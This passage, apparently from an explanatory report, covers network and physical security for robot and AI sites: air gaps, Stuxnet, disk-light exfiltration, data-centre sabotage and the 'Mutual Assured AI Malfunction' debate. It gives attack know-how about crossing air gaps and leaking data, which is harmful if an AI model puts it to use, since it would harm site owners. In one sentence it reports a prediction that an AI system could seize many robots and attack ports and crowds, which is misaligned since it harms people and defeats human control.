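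## Network barriers and where they leak

The Toronto worm spread as far as it did partly because every machine on its test network could reach every other. Most real sites put barriers between their machines and the internet, and many also put them between groups of machines.

Two official guides from 2026 describe current practice. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and agencies in six other countries produced *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and other American departments produced *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology*. Operational technology means programmable systems that sense or control physical things. The guides mainly cover factories and utilities, but robots fit the definition and raise the same difficulty, since a security measure that stops a machine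 or delays its response can hurt someone.

### Firewalls

Data crosses a network in packets, small chunks that each carry their sender's and recipient's addresses. A firewall compares every packet with a list of rules. The NCSC recommends blocking everything by default and letting through only the traffic the rules allow.

The simplest firewall rules filter traffic by address and type of service. Better firewalls also track open connections, so they can admit a reply to a request from inside the network and drop the same packet if it is unsolicited. Some also inspect the contents, so they can let an office computer check a robot's battery but block any command to move the robot.

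Somebody has to maintain the list of allowed machines, and a new machine won't work until it is added. Reading encrypted traffic also creates a risk, because the firewall must decrypt it first, and an intruder who takes over the firewall can then read or alter everything that passes through. The two implants found in Cisco firewalls show that such takeovers happen.

The NCSC also wants every connection to start from inside the protected network, so that outsiders have nothing to connect to. Malware already inside can still connect out, so the list has to cover outgoing traffic as well. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, began with AI agents crossing a network boundary from the inside.

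### Segmentation

Segmentation puts barriers inside the site's network. If the robots have their own segment, an accounts clerk who opens an infected attachment doesn't immediately expose them. Owners can divide the network much more finely, so that a sensor can reach only its own controller. The NCSC points out that without such divisions, a contractor who connects remotely to service one machine may be able to reach all of them.

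To draw the boundaries, the owner has to know which machines need to communicate with each other, and this can be hard to find out on an old site. The usual way to list the devices on a network is to send each one a query, but CISA warns that this can knock older equipment offline. Staff may have to monitor the traffic instead, and putting monitoring equipment on every segment may cost too much.

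Segments also leak through shared accounts. CISA gives the example of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that steals login details from the system that manages a company's office accounts. If the industrial side uses the same accounts, the intruder can log in there too. A shared flaw like this makes several layers hardly better than one. CISA advises keeping the two account systems entirely separate.

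### Checking every request

On many networks, a machine accepts a command just because it came from another machine inside the network. "Zero trust" removes this default trust. Each request must include proof of its sender's identity, and the recipient checks whether that sender is allowed to take that action at that time. A robot set up this way would reject a command from the office printer even if both were on the same network segment.

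This limits what an intruder can do with a foothold, but does little against someone who has stolen a valid key or taken over the computer that commands the robots. It is also hard to add to old equipment. According to CISA, most industrial networks run without authentication or encryption, and applying office-style zero trust to them wholesale is "neither reasonable nor feasible". CISA would generally start with digital signatures on messages, because encryption can delay a time-critical command and an expired certificate can stop machines from communicating.

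An operator who has to stop a robot before it crushes someone can't wait for a login server to recover, so CISA insists on emergency access that bypasses the normal checks. An attacker who gets hold of an emergency account can bypass them too, so the NCSC wants any attempt to use such an account to trigger the site's most serious alarm.

### One-way gateways

A one-way gateway, or data diode, is hardware that can carry data in only one direction. In a common design, one side has a light source and the other has a light detector, with no path back. A firewall can do something similar in software, but unlike a diode, it has a return path that a careless change of settings can reopen.

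Factories typically use these gateways to send readings out to a copy of their records. Office staff can query the copy, and nothing they do reaches the machines. The NCSC notes that such a link may be able to stay open during an attack, even after the owner has cut every other connection.

A one-way gateway controls only the direction of traffic, so malware inside can still send stolen data through one that points outwards, and one that points inwards can admit a malicious file. Some owners install a gateway in each direction, with software between them to manage two-way communication. The NCSC advises against this because the software has to process whatever arrives from outside. One-way traffic is also awkward in daily use because the sender gets no confirmation that the data arrived, and an engineer can't repair a machine remotely through a link that carries only its readings.

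### Air gaps

An air gap removes the network link, so an attack has to come in with a person, an object or a radio signal. It also makes routine maintenance harder, because support staff have to visit the site and updates arrive late. Security software works less well too, since most products that watch for intrusions on individual computers rely on a connection to the vendor's servers.

CISA advises against buying equipment whose security depends on an air gap or segmentation alone, out of concern that isolation creates false confidence. If everyone assumes that nothing can get in, nobody checks the passwords on the machines behind the gap, and one infected drive may then compromise them all.

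### An order and an update at a cheese warehouse

Suppose a dairy uses all these barriers to protect a warehouse where robots turn ageing cheeses and fetch them for customers. A separate safety system stops the robots whenever a person enters an aisle, and the dairy keeps that system behind an air gap.

A supermarket orders 200 cheeses, and the order fits in one packet. The outer firewall admits the packet because its destination is the order server, the only machine that customers may contact. This server is in a buffer zone, a segment between the internet and the rest of the site. It verifies the supermarket's identity and checks that the order has the right format and a plausible quantity.

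The packet stops here, but the order it carried continues to the robots. Once a minute, the computer that schedules the robots asks the order server for new orders. The inner firewall lets the reply through because the scheduler requested it. The scheduler checks the order again and sends a signed instruction to a robot, which verifies the signature and fetches the cheeses. Temperature readings leave the warehouse through a one-way gateway that no order could come in through. But the dairy needs to receive orders to do business, so it has to keep the other route open.

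A thief who steals the supermarket's login can use that route to order 200 cheeses to a new address. Every barrier would let the order through because it is correctly formed. To stop him, the dairy would need a rule for new addresses, such as phoning the customer to confirm.

A software update for the robots takes longer. A staging server in the buffer zone downloads it from the maker and checks its code signature. An engineer tests it on one robot and then waits for a scheduled stop, since CISA discourages patching outside maintenance windows unless the danger of an attack is unusually high. At the agreed time she approves the update, and the robots fetch it from the staging server. The NCSC notes that sites sometimes switch off certain alarms during maintenance to avoid false ones. An attacker's unusual activity is therefore more likely to go unnoticed during this period.

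The safety system needs an update too, but no network cable leads to it, so the engineer copies the file to a USB drive, scans the drive on a separate computer and carries it across. This is normal practice. NIST's *Reducing the Cybersecurity Risks of Portable Storage Media in OT Environments* (2025) lists updating firmware on isolated networks and bringing out logs for diagnosis among the current uses of portable media. A drive used for both carries data into and out of the isolated network. CISA recommends verifying signatures, restricting who may use drives and, where possible, opening files first in a sandbox, an isolated environment where malicious code can't do much harm.

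An update that an attacker altered before the maker signed it, as happened at SolarWinds, could still pass all these checks.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, the best-known malware to cross an air gap, did so at Natanz, an Iranian plant that enriches uranium in centrifuges. Security researchers discovered the worm in June 2010, after it had probably been inside the plant for a year or more. Journalists have reported that the United States and Israel created it to slow Iran's nuclear programme, but neither government has acknowledged this.

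The computers that controlled the centrifuges had no internet connection, but engineers still had to program them, and contractors brought in laptops and USB drives. Stuxnet could infect a Windows computer from a USB drive and spread over local networks. Researchers traced the earliest infections they could date to a handful of Iranian companies, several of which supplied industrial equipment or services. From there, somebody probably carried the worm into the plant unknowingly, although it isn't publicly known who did or whether an agent helped.

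Windows accepted parts of Stuxnet as legitimate because they had valid signatures, made with keys stolen from two Taiwanese companies. On most computers the worm did nothing except spread. When it found the specific arrangement of industrial controllers it was built to attack, it changed the speed of the centrifuges and hid the change from the monitoring systems. Outside analysts estimate that about 1,000 centrifuges broke or had to be replaced.

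Stuxnet's creators couldn't count on sending commands across the air gap, so they built the whole plan into the worm beforehand. That required detailed knowledge of the plant, which few attackers could have obtained. The air gap therefore made the attack much harder, though it didn't stop it. It also failed to contain the worm, which researchers discovered because it had spread to many thousands of computers unrelated to uranium enrichment.

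Scanning the drives might not have helped, because Stuxnet used flaws that antivirus companies didn't yet know about. Controllers that accepted only programs approved by the plant would have been a more serious obstacle. A speed gauge wired separately from the controllers could have shown the operators that their screens were wrong.

In 2008, a worm called agent.btz got into American military networks when somebody plugged an infected USB drive into a laptop. It spread to both classified and unclassified systems, and the Pentagon spent nearly 14 months cleaning up.

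### Reading a disk light from outside a window

Malware behind an air gap can do damage without reporting back, as Stuxnet did, but stealing data requires a way to get it out. In *LED-it-GO*, Guri, Zadov and colleagues (2017) transmitted data by flickering the disk-activity light on the front of a computer. Their work became well known because a drone hovering outside a window could in principle read the light.

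The attack works only on a computer that is already infected. Guri and colleagues assume that the attacker has done this through a supplier, an insider or some kind of deception, and they study only what happens next. Their program reads from the disk to turn the disk light on and pauses to let it go dark. The simplest code uses light for one and darkness for zero. Disk lights flicker all day, so a person in the room has little reason to be suspicious, and at high speeds the blinking is invisible. The program doesn't have to alter the core of the operating system, but it reads the disk directly and switches off caching, which on Linux normally requires administrator rights.

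The other requirement is a line of sight to the front of the computer. The headline speed of 4,000 bits per second needs a dedicated light sensor. Cameras are far slower, because they need about two frames of video for each bit:

bits per second ≈ frames per second / 2

An ordinary camera recording 30 frames per second can read about 15 bits per second. The fastest camera tested, a GoPro, reached 100 to 120. Ignoring errors, a 4,096-bit encryption key takes about four and a half minutes to read at 15 bits per second, and a one-megabyte document takes more than six days, far longer than a drone's battery lasts. Guri and colleagues suggest drones only for small amounts of data such as keys.

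The researchers could make out the light from 20 metres outside the building at night. They took their published daylight signal measurements inside the room, at three to five metres. They say they tested drone cameras, but their table of speeds doesn't include one.

Covering the disk-activity light with black tape defeats the attack, as does turning the computer so the light faces away from the camera. Special window film blocks a camera outside but not one in the room, and a program that reads the disk at random can mask the signal with noise. Detecting the malware by its disk activity is harder, because nearly every program reads the disk.

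The light also carries data in only one direction, so the attacker can't use it to send the malware new instructions. For most sites, the infected USB drive is a much more urgent problem than the drone. The research matters mainly to organisations with secrets, such as signing keys, that fit into a few thousand bits.

### Machines that leave the site

A perimeter works best when the machines behind it stay on site. Suppose the dairy buys a drone to inspect milk tanks at the farms that supply it. The drone leaves in the morning, joins a farmer's Wi-Fi to send a picture, flies past dozens of strangers' phones, and returns to its dock to charge and upload the rest of its pictures. Any malware that infected it on the way is now inside the outer firewall without having passed through it.

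Laptops have carried infections into protected sites for years, but a robot often keeps its radios on all the time, and nobody is watching its screen. A robot with Unitree's Bluetooth flaw could pick up an infection in a car park and pass it to other robots in the charging bay, over a link that no firewall inspects.

Radio weakens the perimeter even for machines that never leave the site. The NCSC warns that a wireless network "is not constrained by the boundary of your site", and a forgotten radio link may be missing from network diagrams. An attacker can also use a drone to bring equipment within range. Center for Internet Security's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)* (2026), a paper from an American non-profit, cites a case reported in 2022 in which two drones carried Wi-Fi attack tools to a financial firm. Investigators judged that the attackers wanted credentials and network access.

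Such cases seem to be rare, or at least rarely noticed. DCNN Magazine reports that researchers at the University of Canberra found no recorded cyber incident involving a drone in Australia, but also found that operators of critical infrastructure have little ability to detect drones. The researchers' partner in the project, DroneShield, sells drone detection equipment.

The Center for Internet Security recommends treating a site's own drones and its suppliers' drones like any other internet-connected device and keeping them off the main company network. The dairy could put the dock on its own network segment, where the drone can send its photographs to one server and reach nothing else. The dairy could also restart the drone after each trip, so that remote attestation can check the drone's software before it rejoins the others.

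Checking every request suits a travelling machine better than a perimeter does, because the checks are the same wherever the machine is. But a drone infected with malware at a farm still has its valid key, so the scheduler would need to require proof of what software the drone is running as well as its identity. Few of the robots described so far could supply that proof. Checks and quarantine also take time. A delivery robot that spends five minutes in quarantine after every ten-minute trip makes a third fewer trips.

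### Whether perimeters are obsolete

Some security specialists consider the network perimeter obsolete. Suppliers log in from other countries, part of the software runs in another company's cloud, and attackers often log in with stolen passwords. These specialists argue that if the perimeter no longer separates trustworthy machines from untrustworthy ones, owners should spend their money on checking requests rather than defending a boundary they can't define.

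A CISA guide says that traditional perimeter defences and implicit trust "are no longer sufficient" for industrial systems. It does not treat network barriers as obsolete, however, and calls segmentation one of the most effective controls these sites have. The NCSC says that the boundary becomes the primary defence where equipment is hard to update or replace.

There are strong practical reasons to keep a perimeter. A controller may run for decades, and many old ones can't verify where a command came from. Replacing a firewall is cheaper than replacing a production line, and staff can often update it without stopping work. A perimeter also sends traffic through a few points where staff can monitor it. Industrial machines tend to repeat the same messages all day, so an unusual one stands out. Persistent attackers are much worse off when defenders are more likely to notice their failed attempts.

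These arguments are weaker for robots. Most are new enough to have the computing power for proper identity checks, and a robot that plans its own route produces less regular traffic than a pump. A buyer who could get robots with separate keys, signed commands and attestation could reasonably rely less on the network perimeter. But the robots that researchers have taken apart mostly lacked these protections, so for now their owners need the perimeter for much the same reason as the owner of a thirty-year-old pump. The official advice may change, as NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) opened a revision of the American guide to securing such systems in January.

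A perimeter also lets the owner disconnect the site from outside networks during an attack. Both the NCSC and CISA tell sites to plan and rehearse this in advance, because pulling the wrong cable can stop a process dangerously. For robots that depend on the maker's cloud, the rehearsal may be the first time anyone learns whether they can work without it.

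## Physical barriers and the threat of sabotage by rivals

Some malware can only be installed by someone with physical access to the machine. To rewrite a robot's firmware through a service port or plug a USB drive into an air-gapped computer, an intruder has to get into the room or persuade someone else to go in. A wall makes both harder, but it doesn't stop a malicious update, a poisoned software package or an instruction hidden in an email. It also doesn't stop a tampered LiDAR sensor, because staff accept the delivery and carry it inside.

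Sites also need protection from physical attacks. In 2026, arsonists set fire to a building that a robot maker used, and Iranian drones hit data centres in the Gulf.

### Fences, guards and distance

A fence usually delays a determined intruder rather than stopping him, and the delay is useful only if somebody is on the way. Suppose the dairy with the cheese robots keeps the computer that schedules them in a locked cage. An intruder needs one minute to climb the fence, three to force the warehouse door and four to cut open the cage. The guard takes six minutes to arrive after an alarm.

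If a sensor on the fence raises the alarm as the intruder starts to climb, he has eight minutes of work ahead of him, and the guard arrives with two minutes to spare. If the only alarm is on the cage, he has four minutes of work left when it rings, and the guard comes two minutes too late. In general, the guard arrives in time if

D > R

where D is the time the intruder still needs after the alarm and R is the guard's response time. The fence and the door add nothing to D if nobody knows that the intruder has passed them. The dairy would therefore do better to put a sensor on the fence than to buy a cage that takes a minute longer to cut. At a remote site half an hour from the nearest police station, few doors are strong enough to make up for the lack of a guard.

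Distance gives the guard more time and weakens radio signals. In open space, doubling the distance cuts a signal to a quarter of its power, so a robot with a Bluetooth flaw is safer in the middle of a large site than beside the street. But an attacker can partly compensate with a better antenna, and the light trigger for the LiDAR malware worked from about 90 metres away. Distance also helps against vehicle bombs, because producing the same blast pressure from twice as far away takes about eight times as much explosive. However, many robot makers work in ordinary city buildings, where the fence is a few metres from the wall.

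### Seals and checks on staff and parts

A tamper seal is a label, wire or coating that changes visibly when somebody opens a casing. It lets the owner see that a machine needs inspection, but it doesn't keep anyone out. For this to work, someone has to record the seal's number, check the seal regularly and take the machine out of service if the seal is broken.

Seals can also be electronic. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on AI and national security, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest adding seals and motion sensors to AI chips, so that a chip could alert the authorities or disable itself after tampering or unexpected movement. They propose this mainly to stop smuggling. At a site at risk of sabotage, self-disabling chips could help an attacker, who might be able to shut them down just by shaking the rack.

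Fences and seals are much less useful against employees, who have keys and a reason to be there. Employers can check backgrounds before hiring, limit who may enter each room and require two people for sensitive work. Screening is not enough on its own because spies are rare, so most of the people it flags are likely to be innocent. Suppose one of a company's 1,000 employees is a spy, and a screening test catches a spy 90 per cent of the time but wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. The test would flag about 50 innocent people, and the chance that any one flagged person was the spy would be less than 2 per cent.

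A company that screens strictly also loses talent. Hendrycks and his co-authors estimated in 2025 that Chinese nationals made up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies, and that many of their colleagues would also struggle to get a security clearance. Removing all of them would send skilled people abroad and still leave any spy who had a clean record. A two-person rule is fairer and probably more useful, since it applies to everybody and doesn't require the company to guess who is disloyal.

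Parts need checking for the same reason people do. A buyer can compare a component with a known good one, X-ray it or read its firmware, but few buyers can do this for every part. An inexpensive precaution is to buy from ordinary stock without telling the seller where the part will go. An attacker who wants to reach one site then has to tamper with many parts, which makes discovery more likely. Buying this way doesn't help if the maker's own firmware is malicious.

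### RAND's five security levels

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND tried to define how much protection is enough. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and someone who copies them can run the model without its maker's safeguards. RAND described five levels of security, each of which should probably stop a particular class of attacker.

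| Level | Attackers it should stop | Approximate scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies on ordinary operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
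| 5 | The most capable states on their highest priorities | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The higher levels combine network and physical barriers. RAND recommends restricting how quickly data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If the weights take up one terabyte and the only outgoing link carries one megabit per second, an intruder would need about 93 days to copy them out, and somebody might well notice in that time. But a terabyte fits on a drive the size of a matchbox, so a company that limits its network link this strictly also has to stop people from connecting drives, and may have to search people as they leave.

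RAND's security levels measure protection against theft. A saboteur can destroy a data centre without reading anything in it, so a site could score well and still be vulnerable to arson. Some protections against sabotage can also make theft easier. Keeping a second copy of the weights in another city protects the owner against a fire, but gives a thief another place to steal them from.

### Keeping robots out

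An outsider may be able to take remote control of a robot that works inside a site's fence. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), another RAND publication, describes such a robot as a potential insider threat. It recommends banning robots from "exceptionally critical sites", such as military command centres and the Oval Office. The ban would cover even simple machines like robot vacuum cleaners, because the danger of spying and sabotage at these sites far outweighs the labour saved.

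In less critical places, they would base the rules on what the robot can do. They would generally allow a vacuum cleaner in an office, but a robot that can move freely, handle objects and run an advanced AI model on its own computer might need a ban or close regulation in sensitive settings. Their guiding idea is to give a robot only the abilities its job requires. An attacker could use a hijacked vacuum cleaner to spy on a room, and could also open the cabinets with a hijacked humanoid.

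Vermeer and colleagues don't list AI companies among the critical sites, but the same reasoning applies to a room that holds model weights or signing keys. The rule would also be easy to enforce there, because a guard can recognize a robot on sight even though he can't tell whether its firmware is genuine.

Some of the other proposed measures have obvious limits. One proposal is to let robots receive software updates only through a cable at an authorised charging station. This would stop an attacker from installing code by radio, but a malicious file from the maker's own server would still come through the cable. Another proposal is for vulnerable sites to broadcast a command for robots to stay away, but a robot whose software an attacker has replaced may ignore it.

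The case for acting early rests on a prediction by Vermeer and colleagues, who worry that a hostile state or an AI system could take over large numbers of robots at once and attack ports, fuel stores and crowds. Nothing like this has happened, and they acknowledge that broad bans would be costly and hard to enforce. Keeping robots out of a few dozen rooms, by contrast, costs little even if the prediction is wrong.

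### The fire at Milrem Robotics

The Estonian company Milrem Robotics makes THeMIS, an unmanned ground vehicle that carries supplies, evacuates wounded soldiers and clears mines in Ukraine. On the night of 14 August 2026, a fire broke out at a building the company used in Tallinn, but nobody was injured. Moise (2026) reports in *Estonia acuză Rusia pentru incendiul de la Milrem Robotics* that a local resident raised the alarm after noticing suspicious activity nearby.

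Latvian authorities detained three Latvian citizens within four days and handed them over to Estonia in September. According to Daily Baltic's *Estonia’s security service says Russia ordered Milrem arson* (2026), searches in Latvia turned up data storage devices and items that the arsonists may have used to start the fire.

Estonia did not accuse Russia at first. *Incendiu la o companie de apărare din Estonia* (Moise, 2026) reported on 19 August that the authorities had presented no public evidence of a direct link between the suspects and the Russian state. On 29 September, Estonia's Internal Security Service said that Russian intelligence had ordered the arson. Meduza's *Estonia accuses Russian intelligence services of ordering arson at defense-robotics company* (2026) reports that the foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, cited the agency's information when he made the same accusation. The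 Kremlin called the accusation baseless, according to the Lebanese news site Lebanon24.

The evidence that somebody set the fire deliberately is fairly strong, since investigators in two countries identified the suspects and a court ordered their detention. The link to Moscow depends on a claim by the Estonian agency, which has not published its evidence. It may have good reasons, such as protecting an informant. A trial could make some of the evidence public, although in September the prosecutor was still investigating the suspects for destroying and damaging property and had not decided to charge them with sabotage.

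The head of the agency, Margo Palloson, says that Russia keeps trying to recruit people in Europe for sabotage and that defence companies face a higher risk. A company can't screen these recruits because they don't apply for jobs there, but it can put a sensor on the fence and avoid depending on one building. In June, Milrem and the Dutch company VDL Defentec opened a second THeMIS production line in the Netherlands, under a programme to send Ukraine more than 100 of the vehicles. A fire in Tallinn would not stop that line unless the line depended on parts from there.

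### Strikes on data centres in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, Iranian drones hit data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud-computing company. Amazon confirmed that drones had "directly struck" two of its sites in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain (AFP, *Drones Hit Amazon Data Centers, Facility In Gulf Amid US-Israel-Iran War*, ETV Bharat, 2026). The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water used to fight the fires caused further damage.

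Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of AWS's size. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had chosen the Bahrain site because it ran work for the American military. Amazon declined to comment on the claim. Several Gulf banks and a ride-hailing service reported disruptions.

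Amazon had prepared for accidents. It divides each region into availability zones, which are separate data centres with their own power and cooling, so that a region can keep working if one zone fails. Suppose that each of three zones has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year. The chance that at least two fail is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 0.03 per cent. But an enemy can hit several zones in the same war. If the yearly chance of such a war is also 1 per cent, the total risk is about 35 times as high. The zones' shared flaw is that they are in the same part of the world.

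The strikes knocked out two of the three Emirati zones. Bahrain lost a second zone in April, which took the whole region offline. In its updates of 15 September, quoted in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026), Amazon gave up on recovering data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirati zones. Most customers had already moved elsewhere, some using backups. AFP also reported that Amazon could not bring some of the sites back into service (*Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers*, Arab News, 2026).

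Iran has claimed more damage than Amazon has confirmed. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports that Iranian state-linked media announced in July that cruise missiles had destroyed the company's central site there. The claim comes from a party to the war, and the site's failure does not independently confirm it because the site had already been offline for months.

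These were general cloud sites. *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, notes that AI data centres are usually much larger, which makes them easier targets, and puts their cost at $50 billion or more per gigawatt. At that price, the five-gigawatt complex the Emirates are planning would cost at least $250 billion. Officials there have discussed building data centres underground and placing drone defences beside them.

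### Defence against drones

A site has to detect a drone before it can stop it. Radar can confuse a small drone with a bird. Receivers that pick up the operator's radio signals miss a drone that follows a planned route without transmitting, and cameras need a clear view. Because each type of sensor has limits, sites usually combine several.

Jamming works if the drone depends on a radio link or satellite navigation, but it does little against one that steers by its own camera. A net or steel cage can stop a small drone from reaching a cooling unit, though a large military drone would destroy both. Guns and interceptor drones can stop larger aircraft, but the falling wreckage can still hit the site, and the damage in Bahrain shows that even a near miss can cause damage. In many countries, private companies are not allowed to jam or shoot down drones and have to call the authorities.

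Repeated attacks are as hard to stop in the air as on a network. Iran sent more than 2,800 drones and missiles towards the Emirates, by The Wall Street Journal's count, and a defence that stopped 99 per cent of them would still let about 28 through. A company that can't afford air defences can keep its backups in another country, which protects the data but not the building.

### The exposure of American data centres

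Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, which has advised the American government on AI security, argued in *America's Superintelligence Project* (April 2025) that American data centres were also badly exposed to Chinese spying and sabotage. Time magazine reported their claim that an attack costing about $20,000 could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for months. They added that important replacement parts come from China, which could delay deliveries during a crisis.

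The attacker in this example would spend one dollar for every $100,000 of data centre. The Harrises published a redacted version of their findings, so outsiders can't easily check the figure. The Gulf strikes later confirmed that a data centre can take a very long time to repair, but Iran carried them out with military drones during a war, so they don't show that a small group could do similar damage in peacetime.

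### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Most owners would respond to the threat of sabotage by building better walls, but *Superintelligence Strategy* draws a different conclusion for the largest AI projects. Its co-authors are Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, co-founder of the data company Scale AI.

The argument about sabotage starts with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that built it first might design weapons that left its rivals defenceless. If the state lost control of it, everyone would be in danger. Rivals therefore have reason to stop the project whether or not they think it will go well. They also have the means, because the data centres are large, fragile and visible. A state that races ahead should expect sabotage before it finishes,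 and may decide that trying isn't worth it.

Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one. They describe a ladder of escalation that starts with spying and moves up through covert sabotage of a model's training, open cyberattacks on data centres or power stations, and physical attacks on the same targets. At the top are wider hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI. They think physical attacks will probably be unnecessary.

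If a physical barrier made a state confident that rivals could not sabotage its AI project, the state would have less reason to hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues compare fortified data centres to missile defences, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Each feared that the other might risk a first strike if it could shoot down the missiles fired in return. By analogy, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree to leave their AI projects unfortified, build data centres far from cities and let rivals inspect them.

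They also doubt that fortification would succeed. They estimate that building a giant data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling it would be difficult, and enlarging it later might be impractical. Hackers and disloyal employees could still get in, and a rival could sabotage the site during the years of construction.

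Hendrycks and colleagues support some barriers. They want AI companies to protect model weights from terrorists and from employees who might publish them for ideological reasons, which is roughly level 3 on RAND's scale. They consider protection against a superpower implausible because it would take years and drive away too many researchers. A fence that keeps out arsonists is compatible with their plan because it would barely hinder an attack by a superpower.

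### Whether rivals can see what they are supposed to stop

Rivals can only threaten the right project at the right time if they know how far it has advanced. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, doubts that they will. Satellites can photograph a data centre and spies can count chips, but a better algorithm leaves no such physical evidence. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers in January 2025 with a model that had cost much less to develop than competing American models.

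A state might see a rival stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, wrongly conclude that superintelligence is near, and attack. It might also miss a real breakthrough. Arnold expects the fear of missing a breakthrough to make mistaken attacks more likely. If each side thinks the other may be about to strike, each has a reason to strike first. Spying can make this worse, because an agent close enough to measure a rival's progress is also close enough to steal it.

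Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that inspections could improve visibility. Their clearest red line, an action that would justify sabotage, is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act.

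They are right that the danger predates their proposal. But a deterrent has to reduce the danger, and this one depends on rivals recognising a recursion while it is happening. A company whose AI systems do nine-tenths of the research may look much the same from outside as one whose systems do all of it.

### Whether the threat is credible

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, accept for the sake of argument that an uncontested AI project could lead to world domination, and ask whether a rival would attack it. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Sabotage might also fail, the victim might rebuild, or the attack might provoke severe retaliation. In 2018, the American government suggested that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders could decide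 that living with American superiority is safer than risking that response.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM works by prevention and doesn't need guaranteed retaliation, so comparing it point by point with nuclear deterrence is a mistake. The saboteur doesn't have to be identifiable, since repeated project failures deter regardless of who causes them. They also argue that red lines can be vague. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would lead to a nuclear response, and no rival has taken the grid down.

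Secret sabotage is hard to reconcile with another part of their argument, that early, limited attacks can communicate that a state has crossed a line. A victim that mistakes the damage for a software bug will fix the bug without learning that it crossed a line. To send a clear message, the sabotage has to be recognizable as an attack, and the victim will then look for someone to punish.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raise an objection that Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that gives up its project in response to a threat loses the project, which is also what it would lose in an attack, so it may as well carry on. Suppose that the project costs C, that success is worth G, and that sabotage destroys the project with probability s but does no other harm. Carrying on is worthwhile if

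(1 − s)G > C

If success is worth ten times the cost of a project, sabotage has to work more than 90 per cent of the time to deter it, and more than 99 per cent of the time if success is worth 100 times the cost. A state that thinks it is racing for world domination will value success very highly, and few kinds of sabotage are reliable enough to deter it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage is useful even if it doesn't stop the project, because the state has to spend money on protection that it would otherwise spend on research, and it may choose less alarming methods. That is plausible, but it is a weaker claim than the name "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" implies, since being able to slow a project down is not the same as being able to ensure that it malfunctions.

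### Whether hardening calms or provokes a rival

Wildeford and Delaney outline an alternative they call risky, in which the United States would harden its AI projects, conceal their progress and promise massive retaliation for any attack. A rival that expects an attack to fail has less reason to attempt one. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, argue that a state that hardens its projects and refuses to negotiate would confirm its hostile intentions, and that its rivals could then justifiably consider more serious steps.

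A simple calculation shows when each side would be right. Let q be the chance, in the rival's estimate, that the project is about to give its owner dominance. Let s be the chance that sabotage would prevent this, L the loss that the rival would avoid, and K the expected cost of retaliation. Sabotage is worthwhile for the rival if

q × s × L > K

Hardening a site lowers s, the chance that an attack succeeds, but it may raise q, the probability the rival assigns to the site holding something worth attacking, because people who build a fortress seem to have something worth protecting. Suppose q is 10 per cent and s is 80 per cent before hardening, so their product is 0.08. If hardening halves s and leaves q unchanged, the product falls to 0.04 and the rival has less reason to attack. If hardening also raises q to 30 per cent, the product is 0.12 and the rival has more reason to attack than before.

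Construction is the most dangerous period. The rival can see the fortress being built, so q is 30 per cent, but the walls don't yet protect anything, so s is still 80 per cent. Their product is 0.24, three times what it was at the start. *Superintelligence Strategy* estimates that this period would last several years longer than the construction of an ordinary data centre. The numbers are invented, but the order of events is realistic, and it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to fortify a project during a race.

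Iran's nuclear programme is the nearest real test. Iran built a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, and Western governments revealed it in 2009. The secrecy and the depth both increased their suspicion, but nobody bombed the plant until June 2025, when the United States used some of its heaviest conventional bombs. Hardening therefore seems to have made Iran look more threatening and left fewer countries able to attack. Iraq's experience also suggests that a state that expects sabotage may decide to hide better. Israel bombed Iraq's above-ground reactor at Osirak in 1981, and Iraq then pursued nuclear weapons in secret at scattered sites.

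Missile defence is a less alarming precedent. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and built some defences. Russia did not attack, but it did develop new weapons that it said could get past them. However, the defences were too small to stop a full Russian attack, so this precedent gives little evidence of how Russia would have reacted to defences that could.

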